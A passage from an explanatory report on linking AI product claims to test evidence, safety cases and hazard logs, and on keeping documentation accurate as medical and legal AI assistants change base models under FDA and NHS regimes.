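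| "Gives no dose if the record shows kidney impairment or has no kidney result from the past 48 hours." | A standard dose builds up in the patient's blood | Set C, 300 questions | Missed refusals: upper limit below 3% | 2 (0.7%; 0.2% to 2.4%) | 2 | P. Novak |
| "Wrongly declines about 2% of questions within its scope." | Delay, or use of a less reliable source | Set B, 900 questions | Wrongful refusals: upper limit below 4% | 18 (2.0%; 1.3% to 3.1%) | 2 | P. Novak |
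| "A qualified pharmacist must check every high-risk dose in the formulary itself." | A wrong dose reaches the ward | Set D, 300 planted errors | Errors caught: lower limit at least 50% | 180 (60%; 54% to 65%) | 2 | P. Novak |
| "Not tested with pasted clinical notes." | The assistant overlooks a detail in the notes | None | None | None | None | P. Novak, who accepted the gap |

Novak can now compare how the two candidates would do if a hospital asked 10,000 questions, a tenth of them about patients with kidney impairment, as in set A. At the observed rates, candidate 1 would make about 150 serious errors, 67 of them about those patients. Candidate 2 would make about 80 in the other 9,000 questions. It would also give a dose in about seven of the kidney questions, and any of those answers could be wrong because the assistant overlooked the patient's kidneys. Even if all seven were wrong,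 candidate 2 would make fewer than 90 serious errors in total.

The drawback is that the assistant gives pharmacists no dose for 1,000 questions, which are often among the hardest, and wrongly declines about 180 others. Novak releases candidate 2 for adults without kidney impairment. A hospital with a large kidney unit might reasonably decide not to buy it.

To bring these patients back into scope, the developer would need a much larger test. Sixty questions were too few, because even with no errors the upper limit would have been 6%. To meet the 2% ceiling, the test would need at least 189 questions, and with exactly 189 the assistant could make no serious errors.

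### Two rows for the case-law assistant

In an invented example, the test set for a case-law assistant has 400 questions, and the law is unsettled on 40 of them. The developer put the settled and unsettled questions in separate rows of its test plan.

| Statement | Hazard | Test set | Criterion | Result and 95% interval | Version | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Finds and summarises the leading judgments where the law is settled." | A lawyer relies on an overruled case or misses the leading one | 360 questions, law as at 30 June 2026 | Serious errors: upper limit below 3% | 4 (1.1%; 0.4% to 2.8%) | 1.0 | Product owner and an outside employment solicitor |
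| "Warns the user where judgments conflict." | A lawyer advises a client that a disputed point is certain | 40 questions, same date | Serious errors: upper limit below 3% | 8 (20%; 10.5% to 34.8%) | 1.0 | Nobody |

The developer may separate the settled and unsettled questions, although the medication assistant's developer could not drop its kidney questions. The lawyers who wrote the reference answers marked the unsettled questions before anyone had seen the assistant's output, so nobody could have chosen the split to improve the score.

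The second row is a clear failure, and changing the statement would not fix it. The developer could write "Not supported where the law is unsettled", but lawyers often start their research to find out whether the law is settled, so they would not know when the exclusion applied. A pharmacist, by contrast, can check whether an exclusion applies by looking up a kidney result. The developer should hold the release until the assistant recognises conflicting judgments and passes a new test. That test will need more questions, since 40 are too few to meet a 3% ceiling even with no errors.

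### The hazard log and the safety case

A buyer can use the table to check each statement separately, but may still ask whether the whole product is safe enough for a particular ward. A safety case addresses that question by setting out a claim, the argument and evidence for it, and the doubts about it. The study protocol *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* contrasts this approach with assuming that a technology is safe because its makers followed certain technical standards.

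The English health service uses a form of this method in its hazard log and clinical safety case report. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the log includes a final assessment of each risk, and the report uses the log to support the case that the system is safe for release.

The table below records the kidney hazard under the headings of a published NHS hazard log, plus two added at the end. The ratings are invented. They combine likelihood and consequence, and a higher number means more risk.

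| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and name | H2, missed kidney impairment |
| Description | The assistant gives a standard dose to a patient who needs a lower one |
| Potential clinical impact | The drug builds up and poisons the patient |
| Possible causes | The pharmacist does not mention the impairment; the record is out of date; the search misses the warning |
| Existing controls | The formulary entry appears beside the answer |
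| Rating before further controls | 4 |
| Proposed mitigations | The assistant declines if the result is abnormal, missing or old; the hospital tells staff whom to call |
| Evidence | Set C: 2 missed refusals in 300 |
| Rating after controls | 2 |

The evidence entry links the statement to a test. Without it, a reader would have to take the fall from 4 to 2 on trust. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, calls for a log that traces each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with version control or timestamps.

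The safety case report for the same product could have this outline.

| Part | Medication assistant |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 1.0 is safe enough for qualified pharmacists at this hospital to use for adult inpatients without kidney impairment |
| Argument | The developer and hospital have identified the serious hazards, each has a control, and tests show that the controls work well enough |
| Evidence | The hazard log and the rows of the linking table |
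| Doubts | All 900 questions came from two hospitals; a patient's kidneys can fail within 48 hours of a normal result; pharmacists may catch fewer errors when errors are rare |

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) recommends separating risk arguments from confidence arguments. A risk argument addresses the hazards themselves, such as how often the assistant misses kidney impairment. A confidence argument gives reasons to trust the evidence about those hazards, such as the graders' independence. Authors often mix the two, which makes the document long and the case for safety hard to find.

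Hawkins also distinguishes two kinds of doubt. Evidence can contradict a claim directly, as when a pharmacist reports that the assistant recommended a full dose for a patient with failing kidneys. It can also weaken the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. For example, if the developer's engineers had seen set C before the test, the refusal might still work, but the result would no longer be good evidence that it does.

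Hawkins's method is to look for such doubts after each step of the argument, before building further on it. Hawkins uses an insulin pump as an example. The top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", and Hawkins defines each term before dividing the claim into three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The developer of the medication assistant would have to define "kidney impairment" in the same way, using a blood result that software can read.

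A good report also states which risks remain. The safety case for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*, which covers shared care records, lists 37 hazards. Fifteen were initially rated 3 or higher, and six were still rated 3 after controls, a level the safety case describes as undesirable. A hospital can plan for those six hazards, which it could not do if the log had rated every hazard "low".

Some ratings depend on work that nobody has done yet. *Transfers of care clinical safety case v1.2* lists the hazard that separate fields for sex and gender could disclose a patient's gender reassignment without consent. It lowers the hazard's rating from 4 to 3, assuming that others will carry out the mitigations in the implementation guidance. This is a reasonable way to write a standard, but a hospital must check that someone has carried out the mitigations before it relies on the lower rating.

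In England, a hospital has the right to ask for the manufacturer's safety case report and must find out which controls the manufacturer has passed on to it, according to *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* by Shahidipour (2026), a regulatory specialist at NHS England. Shahidipour adds that the standards cover medical device software only if it is part of a wider health IT system, such as a drug interaction checker inside a prescribing system. If the medication assistant counts as a medical device and runs on its own, the hospital may have to require the report in its contract with the manufacturer.

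### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

The people who write a safety case usually work for the organisation that wants to release the product. They tend to look for evidence that it is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Hawkins quotes Charles Haddon-Cave's report on the accident, which found that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers."

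Critics and supporters of safety cases draw different lessons from it. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* treats the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident, and cites the report's phrase "culture of paper safety". The report better supports Hawkins, who blames poor practice, because Haddon-Cave concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have saved the aircraft. However, that conclusion offers little reassurance if safety cases are rarely prepared properly.

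Habli, Alexander and Hawkins support safety cases, but they accept that the risk of confirmation bias is a credible criticism and that the method's effectiveness is largely unproven. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research indicating that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of such bias.

A template can make the bias worse. Concentric's *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template* helps hospitals document their use of the company's digital consent software. It has blanks for the hospital's name and local controls, but it already includes the conclusion that the evidence shows the software is "appropriate for clinical use" at that hospital. The template saves work for a small safety team, and the hospital can change the wording, but someone who starts from a finished conclusion has little reason to look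 for evidence against it.

The main argument for writing a safety case anyway is that it exposes hidden assumptions. *Artificial intelligence in health care* quotes the Health Foundation, a British charity, which makes this point and adds that reviewers can then question the evidence more easily. The 48-hour limit in the medication assistant is one such assumption, and it might have gone unquestioned until a developer had to list it as a doubt.

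Several researchers therefore want the work to include a formal search for doubts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that AI developers may set out to demonstrate safety instead of assessing it impartially. It calls for a systematic search for "defeaters", information that challenges any part of the argument. One of its examples is that evaluators under pressure may bias the tasks they set. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for recording and managing each defeater, and applies it in two case studies from different fields.

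People can also fill in a form as a formality, so who writes it matters more than the form itself. The developer should assign the search for reasons to doubt the model to someone whose pay and position do not depend on the release. A table linking each statement to a test result also helps, provided the developer sets the criteria before testing and keeps the failed results, but it does not cover hazards that nobody thought to list.

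### What published documents leave out

Audits suggest that many published model cards lack the information needed for such a table. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the largest early audit, covered 32,111 cards on Hugging Face as of October 2022. Of these, 74.3% described training, but only 17.4% had a section on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Among the cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section and 47% had an evaluation section.

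A model card can include a section but leave out the relevant information. Liang and colleagues found performance results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. Among the top 100 cards, 89.2% of the limitations sections included disclaimers. One disclaimer in the wider sample was that a model "should not be considered a clinical diagnostic tool", which doesn't tell a hospital what anyone tested.

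Those figures are old, but more recent audits find similar gaps. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined 100 Hugging Face cards. More than 90% gave evaluation metrics, and about 60% mentioned out-of-scope uses. Many cards mentioned limitations, but few described them in detail. Developers also used 97 different headings for information about use, so a buyer comparing two cards may struggle to find the same fact in both.

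In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used software to extract information about 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The software found information about limitations for 16.7% of the models and a safety-risk assessment for 9.8%.

| Audit | Sample | Limitations | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, 2022 | 17.4% | 15.4% |
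| Liang and colleagues | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models, 2022 | 39.0% | 47.0% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards, 2025 | Often mentioned, rarely in depth | Over 90% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models, 2026 | 16.7% | None found, possibly a limit of the software |

The rows do not form a trend because the studies measured documentation differently. Liang and colleagues searched for sections by keyword, Mamirov and colleagues graded how fully each card covered a topic, and Erfan and colleagues relied on what their software could extract. Most of the models on the site are also not finished professional products. The studies consistently found that developers document how they built a model more fully than where it fails. Yang and colleagues describe the same imbalance, with too much on performance and too little on risk and accountability.

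The developers of the largest base models may also be disclosing less. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public bodies, reports a notable decline in average scores on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates these companies on 100 indicators. It argues that without adequate documentation, the work of assessing risk shifts from the provider to the institution adopting the model.

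Even for regulated medical devices, public documents often omit basic details of the tests. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the public summaries of 691 devices. Of these summaries, 46.7% omitted the study design, 53.3% the sample size and 81.6% the number of sites. Only 4.5% reported the participants' demographic characteristics. Without a sample size, a hospital cannot work out how uncertain a result is.

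Japan has similar gaps. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* covers 20 approved products, none of which had complete information on age, sex and ethnicity for the tests of the software alone. For 16, the documents gave only the number of cases. One product had a more useful breakdown by make of scanner, with sensitivity for lung nodules ranging from 65% to 69%.

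Most AI devices in the European Union have no public summary to audit. The Medical Device Regulation requires one only for implantable devices and those in Class III, the highest risk class, as *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* notes.

If a public summary is thin, a buyer cannot check the link between a statement and its test result. This does not prove that the testing was poor, because the regulator may have seen a much fuller file. Even a long summary may not help. In *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, Lui and Wang (2026) suggest, as a hypothesis that needs testing, that FDA summaries can contain a lot of technical detail and still give outsiders little to assess fairness with.

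In England, the safety documents are often missing. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025), Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations. Among the deployed digital tools with reported data, 17.3% had safety cases from both the manufacturer and the organisation using them, and 70.1% had no documented assurance. The study covered digital tools of every kind, and a tool without documents may still be safe. Nobody monitors compliance centrally, and participants in focus groups run by NHS England consistently called for stronger tracking.

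No comparable audit of legal products appears to exist. Regulators do not approve these products, so there are no official summaries to examine, and a law firm has to ask the vendor for this information.

Better documentation can be quick to write. A researcher on Liang and colleagues' team wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models in about 40 minutes each. Testing takes more work, but a developer of a medical or legal product should have done it already.

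### Questions for a buyer or reviewer

A reviewer with little time can trace a sample of statements to their rows. If 4 of 40 statements have no supporting test, a random check of 5 has about a 43% chance of finding at least one of them, and a check of 10 has about a 70% chance. The reviewer should therefore trace every statement about a serious hazard, such as a high-risk dose or a missed deadline, and sample only the rest.

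| Question | Sign that the link is broken |
|---|---|
| Which test supports this statement? | The vendor offers the base model's score or the model card as a whole |
| Is the version you tested the one we would use? | The row has no version, or the product has changed since the test |
| When did you set the acceptance criterion? | Nobody can produce a dated test plan |
| How many cases were there, and what is the interval? | The vendor gives a percentage without a count |
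| Which tests did the product fail? | The vendor reports no failures, or has deleted the failed rows |
| Did you remove or separate any cases after seeing the results? | The plan and the report give different numbers of cases |
| What would show that your safety claim is wrong? | The list of doubts is empty, or every doubt has a reassuring answer |
| Which controls do you expect us to carry out? | A risk rating depends on training or checks that our staff have never heard of |
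| Who accepted this result, and could they have stopped the release? | The vendor names a department, or someone whose bonus depends on the launch |

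## Keeping the documents accurate when the model changes

Every result in a release document applies to one version of the product, tested under one set of conditions. A hospital that bought the hypothetical medication assistant in October could be using a different product by March without installing anything, because the base model runs on its supplier's computers and the supplier can change it there.

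### Why release documents expire

Hall Render lists the base model, prompts, retrieval methods, safeguards and the user interface among the parts of a medical product that may change after release. The developer controls most of these, but not the base model, the law, clinical guidelines or what users ask.

| Change | Invented example | What is no longer accurate |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces or alters the base model | The new model declines more questions about opioids | The wrongful refusal rate, and possibly every other result |
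| The document collection grows | The case-law assistant gains the judgments of July to December 2026 | The stated end date and the search results |
| A guideline or law changes | The formulary halves the maximum dose of a drug | The reference answers, since a dose once graded correct is now a serious error |
| Users ask different questions | A hospital opens a stroke unit, and its pharmacists ask more about anticoagulants | The expected overall error rate |

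Adding documents to the collection that an assistant searches can make the product worse. Only a few passages fit into the prompt, so new court judgments may displace an older one that the assistant used to find.

The change in the last row can raise the error rate even if the product stays the same. In the earlier example, 4% of answers about anticoagulants and 1% of other answers had serious errors, so the expected rate was 1.15% when 5% of questions were about anticoagulants. If that share rose to 30%, the expected rate would be 1.9%.

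### Fixing the version and getting notice

Many suppliers offer a base model under both a dated version name and a general name that always points to the newest version. The developer should use the dated name in both the tests and the product.

This protection is temporary, because suppliers eventually withdraw old versions. A supplier may also change the filters around a model without changing the model's name. A developer can avoid both problems by running a downloadable model on its own computers, but must then maintain the model and find its faults without the supplier's help.

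The developer's contract with its supplier should require notice of changes, including changes to filters and refusal policies. Hall Render also advises companies to review their audit rights, service commitments and incident plans. The notice period should be long enough for a complete test. If two pharmacists each spend three minutes on 900 answers, the review takes 90 hours of work between them. The developer also has to write the questions, and may have to repair the product and test it again. Two weeks' notice would be too short for this, though ninety days might be enough. The hospital needs a similar clause in its contract with the developer.

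A small developer may have to accept a large supplier's standard terms. It then needs a way to detect changes that nobody announces.

### Running a standing test set

A standing test set is a fixed group of questions that the developer gives the model on a schedule to see whether its answers have changed. In October 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether a nightly test would be enough to catch a supplier changing a model without notice. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked the public how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such changes.

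The developer should compare results question by question. Suppose the medication assistant made serious errors on 3 of 300 standing questions last month and on 9 this month. It got 8 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and 2 right that it had previously got wrong. If each of the ten changes were equally likely to be for better or worse, at least eight would be for the worse about 5.5% of the time. This justifies an investigation but does not prove that the product has become worse.

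How often to run the test set depends on how much harm a delay in detecting a problem could cause. If a hospital asks 300 questions a day and an update raises the serious error rate from 1% to 3%, each day adds about six serious errors. With weekly runs, about 42 extra errors could occur before anyone noticed, even if the first run after the update detected the problem. Nightly runs shorten the delay but raise more false alarms. If each run has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the developer should expect three or four a year.

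Nightly grading requires software, often another language model. The developer should keep that model at a fixed version too, or a change in the grader could look like a change in the product. The FDA asks whether automated supervisors could do some of the monitoring and, according to Hall Render, recognises that they would also need evaluation.

The developer sees the questions in the fixed set every day, so it still needs to test each new version on fresh ones before release. The fixed set also cannot show whether users have started asking about other things. To check this, the developer can sort a random sample of real questions each month by the dimensions in its scope statement and compare the shares with those it assumed at release.

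### Deciding how much to test again

Before any change is waiting for release, the developer should decide which tests each kind of change needs. Otherwise, a team with a deadline has a reason to call its change minor. The table linking each statement to a test result can help with this decision if the developer marks which components each row depends on.

| Change to the medication assistant | Tests before release |
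|---|---|
| New base model, or any change to the existing one | Every release test, with new questions |
| New standing instructions, filter or search settings | Every row that depends on them, with new questions, and the standing set |
| New or revised formulary entries | New questions about those entries, and the standing set |
| New link to the hospital's kidney results | The refusal test for kidney impairment |
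| Corrected spelling on a help page | None, but someone confirms that no warning has moved |

Small increases in the error rate can add up over several updates. Suppose the serious error rate is 0.9% at release and each of ten updates adds 0.1 percentage points. The rate would reach 1.9%, but comparing any one version with the previous one would probably not reveal the increase. The developer should therefore also compare each version with the original release, and repeat the full test at fixed intervals.

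### Reissuing the documents

Suppose the supplier gives notice that it will withdraw the assistant's base model on 31 March 2027. The developer moves to the replacement and tests it on 900 new questions. Serious errors fall from eight to six, but wrongful refusals rise from 18 to 45, or 5.0%, with an interval from 3.8% to 6.6%. The limit was 4%, so the new version fails despite making fewer serious errors. The developer revises the standing instructions and tests it again on another 900 questions.

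The change record for the version it releases might look like this, with all results invented.

| Entry | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Supplier's earlier version | Supplier's replacement |
| Serious errors | 8 of 900 | 7 of 900 (0.8%; 0.4% to 1.6%) |
| Wrongful refusals | 18 of 900 | 20 of 900 (2.2%; 1.4% to 3.4%); an earlier candidate failed with 45 |
| Doses given despite impaired, missing or old kidney results | 2 of 300 | 3 of 300 (1.0%; 0.3% to 2.9%) |
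| Planted errors caught by pharmacists | 180 of 300 | 174 of 300 (58%; 52% to 63%) |
| What users must do | None | Nothing new; the assistant words its refusals differently |

The developer must then replace the numbers in the published statements and withdraw the old documents. The product should show its version on screen, so that a pharmacist with a printed card can check whether the card still applies. The documents can also give a date by which the developer will review them, even if it knows of no change.

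### Moving a CoCounsel skill to a new base model

*From Testcase to Trust* (Alexander and Nodler, 2025), published by Thomson Reuters, describes how the company moved CoCounsel's Review Documents skill, which extracts information from large sets of legal documents, to a new base model. Alexander and Nodler both work for Thomson Reuters, so this is the vendor's account of its own work. They acknowledge that moving a skill to another model often causes problems, because the company tunes each skill to a particular model.

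An attorney on the reliability team tested the skill in an environment customers could not reach, using a set of test cases for which the attorney had written ideal answers. Such sets can contain several hundred cases or more. Scorecard, an automated grading tool, compared the product's answers with the ideal ones, and the attorney compared the old and new models' scores.

With the new model, the skill repeatedly scored 1 out of 5 on a question asking which medications a patient was currently taking, with names and doses. The only correct answers were two strengths of aspirin. The skill sometimes answered correctly, but when it failed, it missed both and listed drugs the patient no longer took. It failed several other questions for the same reason, but less often.

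The engineers rewrote the skill's hidden prompts, and the attorney retested part of the set after each change. Answers to the question eventually scored 4 out of 5 and passed 99% to 100% of the time, and answers to the related questions passed every time. The company then released the skill on the new model, and the attorney kept testing it several times a day.

The team was right to compare both models on the same cases, find the cause of the failure, and then hold back the release until it had fixed it. An average score might have hidden the failure on the aspirin question, since the company expected the new model to be faster and more accurate overall.

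The account is weaker as evidence that the new version was better. Alexander and Nodler don't give overall scores for either model, a pass mark set in advance, or the number of runs used to calculate the 99% to 100%. If the question passed 100 out of 100 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. They also write that the tool let the attorney extrapolate from the single problem case to all the others. Extrapolating is reasonable for failures with the same cause, but a prompt that demands complete detail might make other answers worse. This risk is lower because the test set changed continuously and other attorneys reviewed answers independently. A law firm would still want the results of a full test on new questions. The post also doesn't mention a change record for customers.

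### Changes the FDA approves in advance

Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer can make certain changes to a medical device without sending the FDA a new submission each time. The manufacturer includes the plan in its marketing submission, and the FDA reviews it along with the device. The plan describes the changes, provides a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* notes that the FDA's earlier draft guidance called for the protocol to include performance measures, a statistical analysis plan and targets that the changed algorithm must meet.

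If the medication assistant were an authorised device, its plan might cover new formulary entries for adult medicines. For each entry, the protocol could require the manufacturer to run the standing set and 20 new questions, which the assistant must answer without a serious error. The assessment would include the risk of a new entry appearing in searches for a drug with a similar name. If an entry failed, the manufacturer could not add it under the plan. The plan could not cover an extension to children, because that would change the intended use.

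Covington reports that the FDA authorised the first predetermined change control plans as early as 2020, before Congress gave it express authority to do so. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a manufacturer's failings in quality management can block approval of a device in the FDA's most demanding review route. In the 510(k) route, the FDA can withhold clearance if the failings pose a serious risk. Quality management matters because the FDA relies on the manufacturer to follow the plan after authorisation. Another company that bases its own 510(k) submission on the device must compare its product with the version that existed before any changes made under the plan.

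These plans suit language models poorly, because a manufacturer cannot describe a base model that its supplier has not yet built. Hall Render identifies the same difficulty with changes to retrieval and prompts. A plan could instead specify tests that any replacement model must pass. Innolitics describes the plans as "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved." This would work for known hazards, such as missed kidney impairment. But a new model may fail in ways that nobody thought to test, so a plan that covers base models should also require a search for new kinds of error.

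A developer outside device regulation can attach a similar plan to its contracts. A law firm would then know in advance that the developer of the case-law assistant may add judgments each month after running a set test, but must give notice and new test results before replacing the base model.

### Master files for base models

The FDA is considering how much control it needs over changes to generative devices. Arnold & Porter reports that the options range from recording the change in the manufacturer's own quality system to requiring FDA authorisation beforehand. Changes made by the base-model supplier are the hardest case, because the manufacturer is responsible for the device but may not know that the model has changed. Covington says the FDA wants comments on two mechanisms, contracts and technical controls.

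The FDA has proposed voluntary, confidential master files, which would give its reviewers more information. Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026) compares such a file to one for a drug capsule. The capsule's maker may not want to tell the drug company what the capsule contains, but the FDA needs that information to assess the drug.

Besides training-data sources and known failures, a file could describe the model's architecture, supported uses, safeguards, results for different groups of patients and whether audit logs are available. The file's commitments about updates would matter most for change control. Applied Clinical Trials notes that filing would not authorise the model for any medical use.

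That gives suppliers little reason to file. According to Innolitics, the FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Medicine is only one market for a general model, and a supplier may not want to promise notice of changes it makes for all its customers. It may also worry about revealing where its training data came from. But one file could serve many device manufacturers, and Innolitics thinks suppliers could use better documentation to attract customers.

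Even a complete file would not reach the hospital, and it would go out of date if the supplier changed the model without updating the file. The developer would still need its own standing tests and a contract requiring the supplier to notify it of changes. The proposal would not help with legal products.

### Less evidence before release, more monitoring afterwards

In its discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for closer monitoring after release. It mentions three ways to monitor: repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real use, and watching for gradual decline.

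Innolitics strongly favours less testing before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, which it proposed at an FDA advisory committee meeting in November 2024. It argues that a study before release measures one version on one population, months before launch, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It also argues that early studies can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Innolitics sells testing and regulatory services to device companies, but its point about versions is a good one. Even a perfect release test reveals little about how a product will perform once the supplier replaces the base model six months later.

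The main objection is that monitoring finds errors only after people have received them. Suppose hospitals ask the medication assistant 10,000 questions a month, and it makes serious errors in 3% of its answers, while its developer believes the rate is 1%. Pharmacists review 100 random answers a month and raise an alarm if they find four or more serious errors. The chance of an alarm in any month is about 35%, so it would take nearly three months on average. By then the assistant would have made about 570 more serious errors than the developer expected. It would almost certainly have failed the 900-question release test, which allows nine errors, before anyone used it.

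If the pharmacists increased their reviews to 600 answers a month and raised the alarm at 12 errors, they would have about a 95% chance of detecting the problem in the first month. With two pharmacists each spending three minutes on every answer, the reviews would take 60 hours a month. Effective monitoring would therefore be expensive, though the exchange may still save money before release.

The FDA's record also gives reason for doubt. Lenz notes that older FDA guidance lets the agency use data gathered after release to settle remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to do so in practice. Lenz adds that the new monitoring ideas may require powers the FDA does not have.

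### What the commenters want

Patients, care providers and device companies were among those who commented on the paper, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Many of their positions date from earlier FDA consultations, and much of the disagreement is about who should do the monitoring.

Groups representing physicians and hospitals told the FDA in October that developers should be responsible for their tools because they are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The American Medical Association calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. In an earlier letter to the FDA, the American Hospital Association said there were gaps in evaluation after deployment and asked the agency to adapt its system for reporting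 harmful events to problems such as hallucinations and gradual decline in performance. RAPS's *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach* reports that after a November 2024 meeting, the American College of Radiology said the FDA needed to update its review pathways for generative products.

Device makers prefer the existing rules. Their trade association, AdvaMed, argued after the same meeting that the FDA's powers before and after release were sufficient. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that device industry groups repeated this argument when the FDA asked about monitoring in 2025, citing the existing quality-system regulation. MedTech Dive reports that the groups also opposed monitoring requirements that would apply to every device.

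The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device manufacturers, base-model suppliers and health systems, wants requirements before and after release to increase with risk. It warned in October that a badly designed framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It also asked the FDA for examples of when shadow deployment would provide reliable enough evidence. In an earlier letter, the Consumer Technology Association also argued against overly restrictive rules, but conceded that existing device rules would probably need "meaningful adaptation" for generative AI.

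Patients who responded to the 2025 request wanted stronger reporting after release, according to MedTech Dive. Their case is strong, because they bear the harm from an error and often cannot tell that software contributed to it. But better reporting would not make up for weaker tests before release, because it depends on someone noticing the error, and the studies of human review suggest that professionals miss many.

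The device makers are right that a general monitoring duty could waste effort on low-risk products, but their reliance on existing rules is less convincing for language models. As Lenz explains, the quality-system regulation requires new verification when a manufacturer changes the design, but a generative product's performance may drift without any distinct change. A hospital's new stroke unit, for example, could affect performance without counting as a design change.

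Providers have a good case for giving developers the main duty of monitoring, since developers can run large tests and compare results across hospitals. But developers need hospitals' help, because if a pharmacist corrects a dose on the ward, the developer will learn of the error only if the hospital records and reports it. For tools that are in certified health record software but are not medical devices, developers' federal duty to disclose how they monitor the tools ends on 28 December 2026, so hospitals will have to arrange monitoring and error reporting by contract.

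Accepting less evidence before release and relying more on monitoring afterward could be reasonable where errors do little harm and users can easily correct them, such as when a tool suggests the wrong leaflet on poison ivy. It would be a bad choice for anticoagulant doses, because a patient could bleed before a reviewer saw the error. A developer that proposes this should state how large an increase in errors its monitoring would detect, how quickly, and who can switch the product off. It should also name the version it would go back to and check that the supplier will still provide it.
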